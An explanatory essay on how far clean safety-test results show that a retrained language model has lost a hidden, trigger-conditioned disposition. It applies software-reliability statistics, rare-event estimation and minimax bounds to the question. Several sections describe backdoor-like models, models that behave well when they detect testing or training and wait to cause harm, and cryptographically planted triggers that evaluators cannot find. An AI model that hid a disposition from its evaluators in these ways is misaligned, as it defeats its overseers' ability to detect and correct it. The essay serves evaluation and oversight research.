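# Measured failure rates and the probability that a hidden disposition survives a fix

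## How often a behavior appears and whether the disposition exists

AI developers often find that a model does something they do not want, such as writing insecure code without a warning. They usually train the model further until the behavior goes away, and then test it. The tests measure a failure rate, the share of test inputs on which the behavior still appears. They give much weaker evidence about whether the model would still behave that way in a situation the tests did not cover. Reliability engineers have for decades distinguished how often a program fails from whether it contains a fault, because a program can run for years without failing and still contain one.

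Suppose two language models, A and B, both used to write insecure code. A developer retrains them and counts 0 failures for each on 1,000 test prompts. The retraining removed the behavior completely from A, but B still writes insecure code whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase, which none of the test prompts contained. If the phrase appears in one in 100,000 real conversations and the developer's service handles a million conversations a day, B will fail about ten times a day and A never will, although their test results are the same.

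The example is invented, but models like B exist. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models that had learned to write insecure code and were then trained further on harmless conversations. Some of them showed no problems on standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original insecure-code data.

B has a *disposition* that A lacks. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur. The phrase is its *trigger*, the feature of an input or situation that sets the behavior off. The retraining was a *corrective fix*, which is any change a developer makes to remove a behavior it has found. A *clean run* is a series of tests in which the behavior never appears.

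Two points from the philosophy of dispositions also apply to models. The first is that a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) makes the general point that nothing an object actually does seems necessary for it to have a disposition. The second is that a glass can be fragile even if packing material keeps it whole when struck. Many philosophers would still call it fragile, since the packing only blocks the process that leads from the blow to the break. An *evaluation-sensitive disposition*, one that stays inactive whenever the model classifies its situation as a test, resembles the packed glass, with the test as the packing. Some philosophers write the packing into the condition, so that the glass is disposed to break when struck without packing. Similarly, the trigger of an evaluation-sensitive disposition can be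 defined to include the absence of any sign of a test. A test that the model classifies as one then never contains the trigger, whatever phrases are in it.

### A rate belongs to a model and a set of inputs

The *test distribution* says how likely each input is to turn up in testing, and the *deployment distribution* says the same for real use. The *test rate* is the probability that the behavior appears on an input drawn from the first, and the *deployment rate* is that probability for the second. *Trigger exposure* is the share of inputs in a distribution that contain the trigger. If *e* is the exposure, *q* the probability of the behavior when the trigger is present and *r* its probability when the trigger is absent, then

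rate = *e* × *q* + (1 − *e*) × *r*.

For B in real use, *e* is 1 in 100,000, *q* is 1 and *r* is 0, so the deployment rate is 0.001%. If the developer wrote the test prompts by hand and never thought of the phrase, exposure in the test distribution is zero, and even a million tests would produce no failures. Drawing the 1,000 prompts at random from real traffic would still leave a 99% chance that none of them contained the phrase.

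Conventional software has the same problem. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe programs that stop doing their critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. The operating record that a supplier gives a customer will usually contain no example of this. If the customer's inputs include that combination but otherwise match the record, the customer will see failures that do not appear in the record. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the usual statistics hold only if the past and future input distributions are identical, and that "very similar" is not enough. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had made the general point that a program's reliability means its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system,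 for example, can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

Tests of language models differ from real use because developers deliberately write difficult prompts or pick ones that caused trouble before, and models sometimes work out that they are being tested. To avoid these problems, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations from earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. Their predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. In the largest error for GPT-5.4, however, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a form of cheating they call calculator hacking and then observed 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the state of the model's tools, and less to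 changes in what users wrote, so "input" has to mean the model's whole situation.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built artificial prompt distributions that anyone can reproduce. Their estimates for the same behavior differed substantially between distributions, so they treat a failure probability as a property of the model and the distribution together, and warn against reading their figures as rates in real use.

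### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty about it

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use a coin to explain two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, and studying the coin further will not help. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world. A real coin may be biased, and someone who does not know the bias is also uncertain about a fixed number, the probability of heads. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world. Tossing the coin many times reduces it, because the share of heads approaches that probability.

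Uncertainty about whether the next user of B will type the phrase is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether the model on the developer's server is like A or like B is epistemic. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are already fixed, so whether it has the disposition does not depend on chance. The developer can have a *credence* about this, which is a degree of belief from 0 to 1 that a claim is true. The *probability of absence* is the credence that the disposition does not exist at all.

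The coin is in one respect an easier case than the model, because every toss is direct evidence about the coin's bias and more tosses reduce the uncertainty. A developer who tests B on prompts without the phrase gets no direct evidence about what B does with the phrase, and can remain almost as uncertain after a great many such prompts as before.

Littlewood and Rushby also offer an aleatory reading of the chance that a program has a flaw. They treat the program as a random draw from all the programs that its development process could have produced, so the chance is the share of those programs that are flawed. For a repaired model, the equivalent is the share of models that would still have the disposition if the same fix were applied many times with different random seeds. If anyone knew that share, it would be a good basis for a credence about a single model, but it would not establish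 whether the model the developer released still had the disposition.

Here, "aleatory" and "epistemic" describe the uncertainty of the person assessing the model. Machine-learning papers often use the words differently. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies them to a language model's answers, so the model faces aleatory uncertainty when it has to predict a fair coin flip and epistemic uncertainty when it lacks some piece of knowledge.

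### Where chance enters for a language model

Ladkin and Littlewood model an ordinary program as a fixed function of its input. The program always succeeds or always fails on a given input, and the only randomness is in which input arrives. That randomness is enough to make a failure rate meaningful, even though every failure has a definite cause in the code.

A language model usually adds another source of chance. It assigns probabilities to the possible next words and draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and compliance in the next. Evaluators can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable word, as Eshra and colleagues did. Otherwise, the results vary for two reasons, which Wang (2025) separates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* into data variance, from the choice of test questions, and prediction variance, from the random selection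 of the model's answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behavior. The test rate is the average of these probabilities over the test distribution, so very different models can have the same rate. For example, a model with a 1% chance of failing on every prompt has the same 1% test rate as a model that always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest.

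| | 1% chance on every prompt | Certain failure on 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1% | 1% |
| Data variance | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Prediction variance | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Chance of a clean run: 10,000 prompts, one answer each | practically zero | practically zero |
| Chance of a clean run: 100 prompts, 100 answers each | practically zero | 37% |

With one answer per prompt, the number of failures does not distinguish these models. Repeated answers to the same prompts can, because the first model's failures are spread over many prompts and the second model's are concentrated on a few. The last row shows the drawback of repetition, which is that fewer prompts are tested. More than a third of the time, none of the 100 prompts contains the second model's trigger, so all 10,000 of its answers are clean. In deployment, if users produced the trigger twice as often as the test prompts did,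 the second model's failure rate would double and the first model's would stay at 1%.

Real models seem to fall between the two. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have a small but positive probability of eliciting the behavior, including prompts that the model nearly always refuses. They also report that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a model like B is the extreme case of this pattern.

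### Three quantities and two camps

In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) explain the relationship between three quantities that software assessors had tended to confuse. They consider a program that faces a series of independent demands. A demand might be an entire aircraft flight or an event at a power plant that requires a shutdown.

- *P*<sub>perf</sub>, the *probability of perfection*, is the probability that the program would handle every possible demand correctly.
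- ϑ, the *failure rate*, is the probability that it fails on a single execution.
- *P*<sub>surv</sub>(*T*) is the probability that it gets through *T* executions without a failure.

A program can survive because it is perfect, or because it is faulty and the fault happens not to show. If ϑ is the failure rate of the program in the faulty case, this gives

*P*<sub>surv</sub>(*T*) = *P*<sub>perf</sub> + (1 − *P*<sub>perf</sub>) × (1 − ϑ)<sup>*T*</sup>.

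The last factor approaches zero as *T* grows with *P*<sub>perf</sub> fixed, which matters a good deal for systems used for a long time.

A perfect system has a failure rate of exactly zero. An assessor can therefore describe their beliefs with one distribution that puts a lump of probability on zero and spreads the rest over positive rates. Statisticians call this a *spike-and-slab prior* when it describes beliefs held before seeing the evidence.

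Littlewood and Rushby use "perfection" to mean only the absence of critical failures, so a program with many minor defects can qualify. Similarly, a model can be free of one disposition and have many other failings. Definitions also differ in which demands they cover, which matters more here. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, call a program perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. B would meet that definition in any environment where nobody ever typed the phrase. The probability of absence follows Bertolino and Strigini's stricter definition, which covers every possible demand and which B fails wherever it runs.

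Bertolino and Strigini wrote their paper because two camps of assessors could not compare their evidence. The "statistical" camp ran software under realistic conditions, counted failures and inferred ϑ, generally assuming that *P*<sub>perf</sub> was zero. The "perfectionist" camp relied on careful development, inspections and formal proofs, and wanted confidence that no defect remained. If one assessor shows that a program very probably fails less than once in 10,000 runs, and another rigorously checks its code, nobody can say whose evidence is stronger, because each supports a different claim. The test record limits how large ϑ can be without showing whether it is zero, and the code check doesn't show how often a defect it missed would cause failures.

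Safety standards mostly prescribed methods for avoiding defects, while risk analysts asked for failure rates, and industry practice hid this mismatch. One way to bridge the gap was to claim that a team that followed the methods listed for a given reliability level had achieved that level. Bertolino and Strigini call this claim unjustifiable. The people they knew who approved life-critical software instead saw an extra verification step as a way to raise the chance that the software had no dangerous defects.

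Each kind of evidence covers a gap in the other. A *P*<sub>perf</sub> of 0.99 does not indicate how bad the one imperfect program in a hundred would be. A single realistic test can expose or rule out a defect that is certain to destroy the mission, such as the one in the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket.

Reporting 0 failures in 1,000 tests provides statistical evidence. If a developer also says that retraining removed the disposition, that is a perfectionist claim about one behavior and needs separate support. Bertolino and Strigini found such claims plausible mainly for very simple programs, or for narrow kinds of failure that a proof or similarly rigorous checks had excluded. Large language models are far from simple, and their behavior is far from being verified that rigorously.

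Bayes' rule puts both kinds of evidence on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines a *prior* as the set of credences someone holds before new evidence. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. To get the *posterior*, the credences after the evidence, one multiplies each prior credence by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the developer starts with a credence of 50% that the model is like A and 50% that it is like B, and draws the 1,000 test prompts from real traffic. A clean run is certain if the model is like A and has a probability of 99% if it is like B, so a clean run raises the credence that the model is like A from 50% to 50.25%.

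## What clean test results say about the rate, and where they stop

### The limit from zero failures

The calculation for models A and B started from a prior credence. An assessor can also get a limit on the test rate from a clean run alone. Suppose the tests are independent and each has the same probability *p* of showing the behavior. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tests all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The assessor chooses a small probability α, such as 5%, and finds the rate at which a clean run would be exactly that unlikely:

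(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = α, so *p* = 1 − α<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

If the true failure rate were above the upper limit, a clean run of *n* tests would have had a probability below α. For large *n*, the limit is very close to ln(1/α)/*n*, which is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence (α = 0.05) and 4.6/*n* at 99% (α = 0.01).

| Clean tests | Upper limit at 95% | Upper limit at 99% | Failures per million conversations at the 95% limit |
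|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% | 3,000 |
| 4,603 | 0.065% | 0.10% | 650 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.046% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 0.00046% | 3 |

The third row shows that 4,603 clean tests support a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where that rate was the target for the main, software-based protection system. A hardwired backup system had a target of 1 in 10,000, which would take 46,050 clean tests to support at the same confidence.

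After 1,000 clean tests, the developer of A and B can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate in tests is below 0.3%. If real use matched the tests, that limit would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day in a million daily conversations, while B actually fails about ten times a day. The developer would need about 300,000 clean tests to lower the limit to B's actual rate of 1 in 100,000. The limit falls only in inverse proportion to the number of clean tests, so it never reaches zero.

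In the classical usage, as Salako and Zhao explain it, "95% confidence" means that a program that misses the target would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This is different from being 95% sure that the program meets the target, which also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before testing.

### When the answers are not separate tests

In the formula, *n* is the number of independent tests, which is often far smaller than the number of answers. Suppose an evaluator samples 100 answers to each of 8 questions, and all 800 are clean. Using *n* = 800 gives a limit of 0.37% at 95% confidence. But if each question either always or never produces the behavior, the 99 repeat answers to it add no information, so *n* is 8 and the limit is 31%. Even that limit assumes the evaluator drew the 8 questions at random. If the evaluator picked them by hand, the clean results put no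 limit on the rate over any wider set of questions.

Most cases lie somewhere between 8 and 800. Survey statisticians, who have the same problem when they interview many people in a few towns, use the formula

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where *k* is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same question.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Upper limit at 95% |
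|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0.37% |
| 0.1 | 73 | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 17% |
| 1 | 8 | 31% |

The middle rows are only a rough guide, because the formula comes from the variance of an average and not from the probability of a clean run. When every answer is clean, the evaluator also cannot estimate ρ from the answers, because they do not vary. The evaluator has to take a value from elsewhere, such as the same model before the fix, and the fix may have changed ρ.

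Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that the choice of prompts and the number of answers both affect the measured failure rate. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training and found that testing one answer per request missed many small probabilities of a harmful reply. When they took only the most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

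They then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without any attempt to trick the models. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. An evaluator who sampled 10,000 answers to the original would almost certainly see no harmful replies and would learn nothing about the reworded version.

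The best way to set a limit on the test rate with a fixed number of answers is to draw a new prompt for each answer. The formula then holds exactly, even if some prompts are much riskier than others, because each draw has the same average chance of failure.

Test results can depend on each other even when every prompt is different. For example, a developer may write all the prompts from one template, or the model may recognize the whole set as a test. Salako and Zhao describe such cases with a model that Klotz published in 1973. Its parameters are *x*, the overall probability of failure, and λ, the probability that one failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals *x*. If λ is 1, the first result determines all the others, so the system either passes every test or fails every test. A clean run of any length then has probability 1 − *x*, and a million tests provide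 no more evidence than one. A system that fails slightly more often than 1 time in 10,000 would pass all million with a probability of almost 0.9999.

Assessors seldom know λ, but they can allow for doubt about it. Salako and Zhao use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which takes the prior that gives the lowest confidence in the system while still fitting an assessor's stated beliefs. They imagined three assessors who each gave a 5% credence to positive correlation between successive results and 5% to negative correlation. At first, clean tests raised each assessor's confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000 nearly as fast as independent tests would have. Then confidence peaked and fell toward zero. A system with a positive failure rate should eventually fail if the tests are independent, so a very long clean run favors the explanation that the system is bad and the tests are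 too alike to reveal it. Doubt about negative correlation made almost no difference.

The collapse depends on giving no credence to the system being perfect. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 70% confident before testing that the system has no faults, a simple spike-and-slab prior. As clean tests accumulate, this assessor's confidence rises toward a ceiling, which their formula puts at about 93% if the assessor has a 5% credence in positive correlation. More clean tests cannot raise confidence above that ceiling, because a perfect system and a bad system with perfectly correlated tests can both produce them.

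Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary ways for an unreliable program to produce a long clean run. The tests may be easier than real use, or the checker may miss failures. For language models, the checker is usually another model that grades the answers. If it catches each failure with probability *s*, the clean run limits only *s* × *p*, the rate of detected failures, so the upper limit on the failure rate *p* is 1/*s* times as high. A grader that catches a random 80% of failures raises the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800.

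Random misses are therefore a fairly small problem. The greater danger is a type of failure the grader never recognizes, such as a subtle security flaw in otherwise good code. For that type *s* is zero, and no number of clean tests can put an upper limit on its rate. Angell and colleagues list grader error among the limitations of their own estimates and warn that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harmful behavior that escapes detection.

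### Rates too low to sample

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 million, a developer needs about 300 million tests without a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compare several ways of estimating such low rates. They point out that when the rate is well below 1/*n*, *n* tests nearly always produce no failures, so a developer cannot use the results to distinguish a rate of 10<sup>−10</sup> from one of 10<sup>−20</sup>.

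In *importance sampling*, the evaluator draws inputs from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the alteration. If a failing input is 1,000 times as likely in the altered distribution as in the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is right on average, but the evaluator has to find inputs that cause the failure, so the method doesn't work if the failure depends on a trigger phrase that nobody can guess.

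*Activation extrapolation* estimates the probability of a behavior without needing a failing input. The evaluator records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of it falls in the region that would produce the behavior. One version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. The evaluator can then pair every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recorded activations give about 4.3 billion combinations.

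Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and activation extrapolation on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The behavior they looked for was a model ranking a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most probable next one. The inputs were artificial strings, such as random hexadecimal characters. They first measured the true probabilities, which were between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>, with about 4.3 billion samples, and then limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling generally did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

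The Alignment Research Center is still more interested in methods that do not need a failing input. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 10<sup>−40</sup>, which is too small to measure by sampling. The document also considers a model with a hidden disposition, which deliberately behaves well during training and waits for a chance to cause harm. Such a model would probably misjudge its situation now and then, so its failure rate on training inputs would be tiny but still far above that of a harmless model. Even a crude estimate might therefore distinguish the two. However, the researchers say that their methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

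Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, later ran the methods on the same small models, with mixed results. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Activation extrapolation avoided the zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method breaks the rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. An estimate of zero for a hidden disposition may therefore mean only that the search failed.

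The center's latest result uses no samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a description of the input distribution and use the network's weights to calculate, layer by layer, roughly how the activations are distributed. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, they estimated probabilities around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. But these were simple networks with random weights, and the inputs were drawn at random from a normal distribution. The method does not handle the structure that training gives weights, and Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem. A disposition left over from training is part of that structure, so the method cannot yet distinguish A from B.

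Other researchers estimate the probability of rare answers instead of rare inputs. Angell and colleagues make a less safe copy of the model by shifping its activations away from refusal, sample answers from the copy, and reweight them to match the original. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of a copy and periodically shift effort toward partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

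Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability of each test prompt and extrapolate from the highest ones to forecast the highest in a much larger set. Suppose that 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and 0.1% have one of at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. For prompts that are ten times rarer, the exponent is then two-thirds as large (−4 instead of −6). The method assumes that this factor stays the same. The exponent is therefore about −2.7 for the top 0.01% of prompts and about −1.8 for the top 0.001%, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. A deployment with 100,000 prompts should contain about one with at least a 1.7% chance of producing the behavior, even though a test with 1,000 prompts would probably have been clean.

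Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test set. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. In one set of experiments, they used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a simulated deployment of 10,000 to 90,000 would be to elicit instructions for making dangerous substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time.

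These forecasts work if risk rises smoothly from ordinary prompts to the worst ones. Model B's risk jumps as soon as the phrase appears, and the ten highest values in a test set without the phrase don't help predict it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

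The methods differ in what varies at random, and so in what their figures mean.

| Method | What varies | Distribution the figure applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from a clean run | Prompts and sampled answers | The distribution from which the evaluator drew the prompts |
| Importance sampling over inputs, activation extrapolation | Inputs only | Artificial strings of independently drawn tokens |
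| Layer-by-layer calculation without samples | Inputs only | Random numbers from a bell curve, in an untrained network |
| Sampling from a less safe copy | Answers only | The model's answers to one fixed prompt |
| Forecasting from near misses | Prompts, and in some forecasts also answers | The test distribution, on the assumption that deployment has the same one |

Each of these figures is a deployment rate only if deployment has the distribution in the last column. If it does not, but no input is more than *K* times as common in deployment as in testing, the deployment rate is at most *K* times the test rate. This is one reason to want estimates as low as 10<sup>−9</sup>, since the bound would stay low even for a large *K*. But if users produce even one input that could never turn up in testing, no finite *K* exists.

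### Triggers that are rare in testing and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) mathematically analyzes how wrong an evaluator can be when a trigger is rare in testing but common in use. The paper's example is an autonomous car that hardly ever encounters snow in testing but is then driven in snow every day. "Black-box" means that the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

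The analysis has four quantities. Trigger exposure is ε in testing and δ in deployment, with δ larger than ε. The evaluator runs *m* tests. Harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the *loss gap* *L* is the difference between the average harm on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. Compared with a safe model, a model with the disposition therefore causes at least δ*L* more harm per input in deployment. The evaluator has to estimate the average harm in deployment from *m* random draws from the test distribution. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the evaluator uses, there is a model for which the average error is at least

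(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>.

This is a *minimax* bound, meaning a lower limit on the worst-case error of even the best method.

Suppose the trigger occurs in one in a million test prompts and in 1% of real conversations, and that it always causes the maximum harm, while other inputs cause none. Then ε is 10<sup>−6</sup>, δ is 0.01 and *L* is 1. With 10,000 tests, (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup> is 0.99 and the bound is about 0.0025. The true failure rate is either zero or 1%, and for one of the possible models the evaluator's estimate must be off by at least a quarter of a percentage point on average.

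In the same example, 10,000 clean tests put an upper limit of 0.03% on the test rate at 95% confidence. The limit is correct, since the unsafe model's test rate is 0.0001%, but the model's deployment rate is 1%, more than 30 times the limit.

The proof compares two models, one safe and one with the disposition, which behave identically whenever the trigger is absent. A fair coin decides which one the evaluator receives. With probability (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, none of the tests contains the trigger, and the results then can't help the evaluator tell the models apart. Any estimate must be off by at least half of the gap δ*L* for at least one of the models. The coin picks that model half the time, so the average error in this case is at least δ*L*/4. The worst case over the two models must be at least as bad as this average.

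The factor of one quarter understates the evaluator's minimum error because it leaves out the error made when the estimate is on the right side. For any single estimate, the errors for the two models add up to at least the gap, so their average is at least half the gap. Including those errors doubles the bound in the example to about 0.005.

An evaluator can notice the difference only if at least one test contains the trigger. Srivastava shows that ln(1/η)/ε random tests are enough to include the trigger with probability 1 − η, where ε is the trigger exposure, the fraction of inputs that contain it. The algebra is the same as for the limit from a clean run, with trigger exposure in place of the failure rate. For an exposure of 1 in 1,000 and a probability of 99%, the formula gives 4,606 tests, slightly more than the exact number, 4,603, because it uses an approximation. For an exposure of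 one in a million, it gives about 3 million tests for a 95% probability and 4.6 million for 99%. If the model misbehaves on only half of the inputs that contain the trigger, seeing a failure takes twice as many tests.

A developer who does not know the trigger also does not know ε, so they cannot tell when they have tested enough. Drawing the tests from real traffic removes much of the problem. In the example, exposure in testing would rise to 1%, and the chance that 10,000 tests all missed the trigger would be about 2 in 10<sup>44</sup>. The tests would still miss triggers that are also rare in real traffic, but those triggers would do less harm per conversation. With 10,000 tests and equal exposure in testing and use, the bound cannot exceed about 0.00001.

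Real evaluators also do more than draw prompts at random. They look at the answers and choose the next prompt accordingly, and this could help if triggers had a pattern. For his second main result, Srivastava therefore constructs triggers with no pattern at all. A random function assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the trigger consists of all inputs with a number below ε. Each new prompt then has a probability of exactly ε of being a trigger, however cleverly the evaluator picks it, and *m* prompts have at most an *m*ε chance of including one. For evaluators of this kind the worst-case error is at least

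(ε*L*/4) × (1 − *m*ε).

This bound contains ε where the first one had δ, so it is much weaker. With the numbers from the example, it is about 0.00000025, a ten-thousandth of the first bound. The construction scatters a trigger at random over all inputs, which gives the trigger an expected exposure of ε in any distribution, including deployment. As Srivastava notes, the construction therefore cannot by itself make δ much larger than ε. The result shows that choosing prompts cleverly does not help against a patternless trigger, but it does not show that such a trigger could be rare in testing and common in use.

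Srivastava uses cryptography to get a large difference against an evaluator who chooses prompts freely. Suppose each input comes with a code, and the model misbehaves only when the code is valid. Someone in the deployment environment has a secret key and can attach a valid code to every input, so δ is 1. An evaluator without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid code. The argument relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the evaluator can run the function that checks the codes. It describes a deliberately planted trigger much better than one that training left by accident.

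All of these results describe the worst case, in which a model is indistinguishable from a safe one whenever the trigger is absent. Srivastava says that they do not imply that typical trained models are like this. The triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found had an obvious pattern, and an evaluator who knew about the models' earlier training data would have a good idea of where to look. A model may also behave slightly differently from a safe one on inputs without the trigger, in which case even random tests provide some evidence.

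The first bound also does not depend on how likely each of the two models is. Suppose an assessor starts with a 1% credence that the model has the disposition, sees 10,000 clean tests and estimates a deployment rate of zero. In the example, the assessor's expected error is 1% of 1%, or 0.0001, far below 0.0025. This lower figure comes almost entirely from the initial 1% credence, because the tests had a 99% chance of all coming out clean even if the model had the disposition.

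## Updating the probability that the disposition is still there

The assessor in that example treated absence as a separate hypothesis and gave it a credence of 99% before testing. Many statistical analyses instead spread probability smoothly over the possible values of the failure rate. This makes the probability of absence exactly zero, and no number of clean tests can raise it.

### Why a smooth prior rules out absence

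Suppose an assessor starts with a uniform prior, which treats every test rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The probability that the rate falls in a given range is then the width of that range, so the range from 0 to 0.01 has a probability of 1% and the range from 0 to 0.0001 has a probability of 0.01%. The single value 0 has no width, so its probability is zero.

After *n* clean tests, the assessor multiplies the height of the curve at each rate *p* by the likelihood (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> and rescales the result so that its total area is 1. The new curve is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. It is highest at zero and gets steeper with every clean test, but the area over the single point *p* = 0 is still zero. That area also stays zero for any other smooth starting curve, even one that lies almost entirely near zero.

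This does no harm if the assessor only wants to know roughly how large the rate is. After 1,000 clean tests, the uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the test rate is below 0.3%, which agrees with the classical limit. The trouble appears over a long run of future inputs. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, give the chance that the next input is also clean as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the chance that the next *z* inputs are all clean as

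(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *z* + 1).

After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 1,001 inputs are all clean is one half, and the chance that the next million are is 0.1%. If real use matched the tests, the developer of models A and B would have to be 99.9% sure of a failure on the first day, whichever model they had, even though A never fails.

### The rule of succession and Jeffreys's remedy

The formula (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) is the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years of history and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. The same rule gives longer predictions much lower probabilities. The chance that the sun rises every day for the next 4,000 years is 56% (Zabell 1989, *The Rule of Succession*), and the chance that it rises on all future days is zero.

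Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, illustrated the difficulty with a bag of *n* counters in which every possible number of white ones is equally likely. Someone draws *m* counters without putting any back, and all of them are white. The chance that the next one is white is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2), as in Laplace's rule, but the chance that every counter in the bag is white is only (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1). For 1,000 draws from a bag of a million, that is about 0.1%. A law of nature covers far more cases than anyone has observed, so Broad concluded that counting favorable cases could never make such a law probable.

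Zabell explains that the low figure comes from the starting assumption. If all *n* + 1 possible mixtures are equally likely, "all white" starts with a probability of 1/(*n* + 1), or about one in a million for the large bag. It therefore takes a great deal of evidence to make "all white" probable.

Some people accepted the result, including the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan. He wrote in 1838 that no finite experience could make it at all probable that the future would always match the past. He later called such figures minimums, which other knowledge could raise. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys changed the prior instead. Within about a year of Broad's paper, they pointed out that a general law can become probable if it starts with some probability of its own.

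The biologist J. B. S. Haldane put this idea into a formula in 1932, and Jeffreys published a version for finite populations a year later. As Wagenmakers and colleagues present it, Haldane's approach assigns the law a prior probability of one half and spreads the other half uniformly over the alternatives. After *n* favorable cases and no exceptions, the probability that the law holds in every future case is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is the probability Laplace gave for the next case alone. After 10 favorable cases, the chance that the next 11 are also favorable is 96% under Haldane's prior and 50% under Laplace's.

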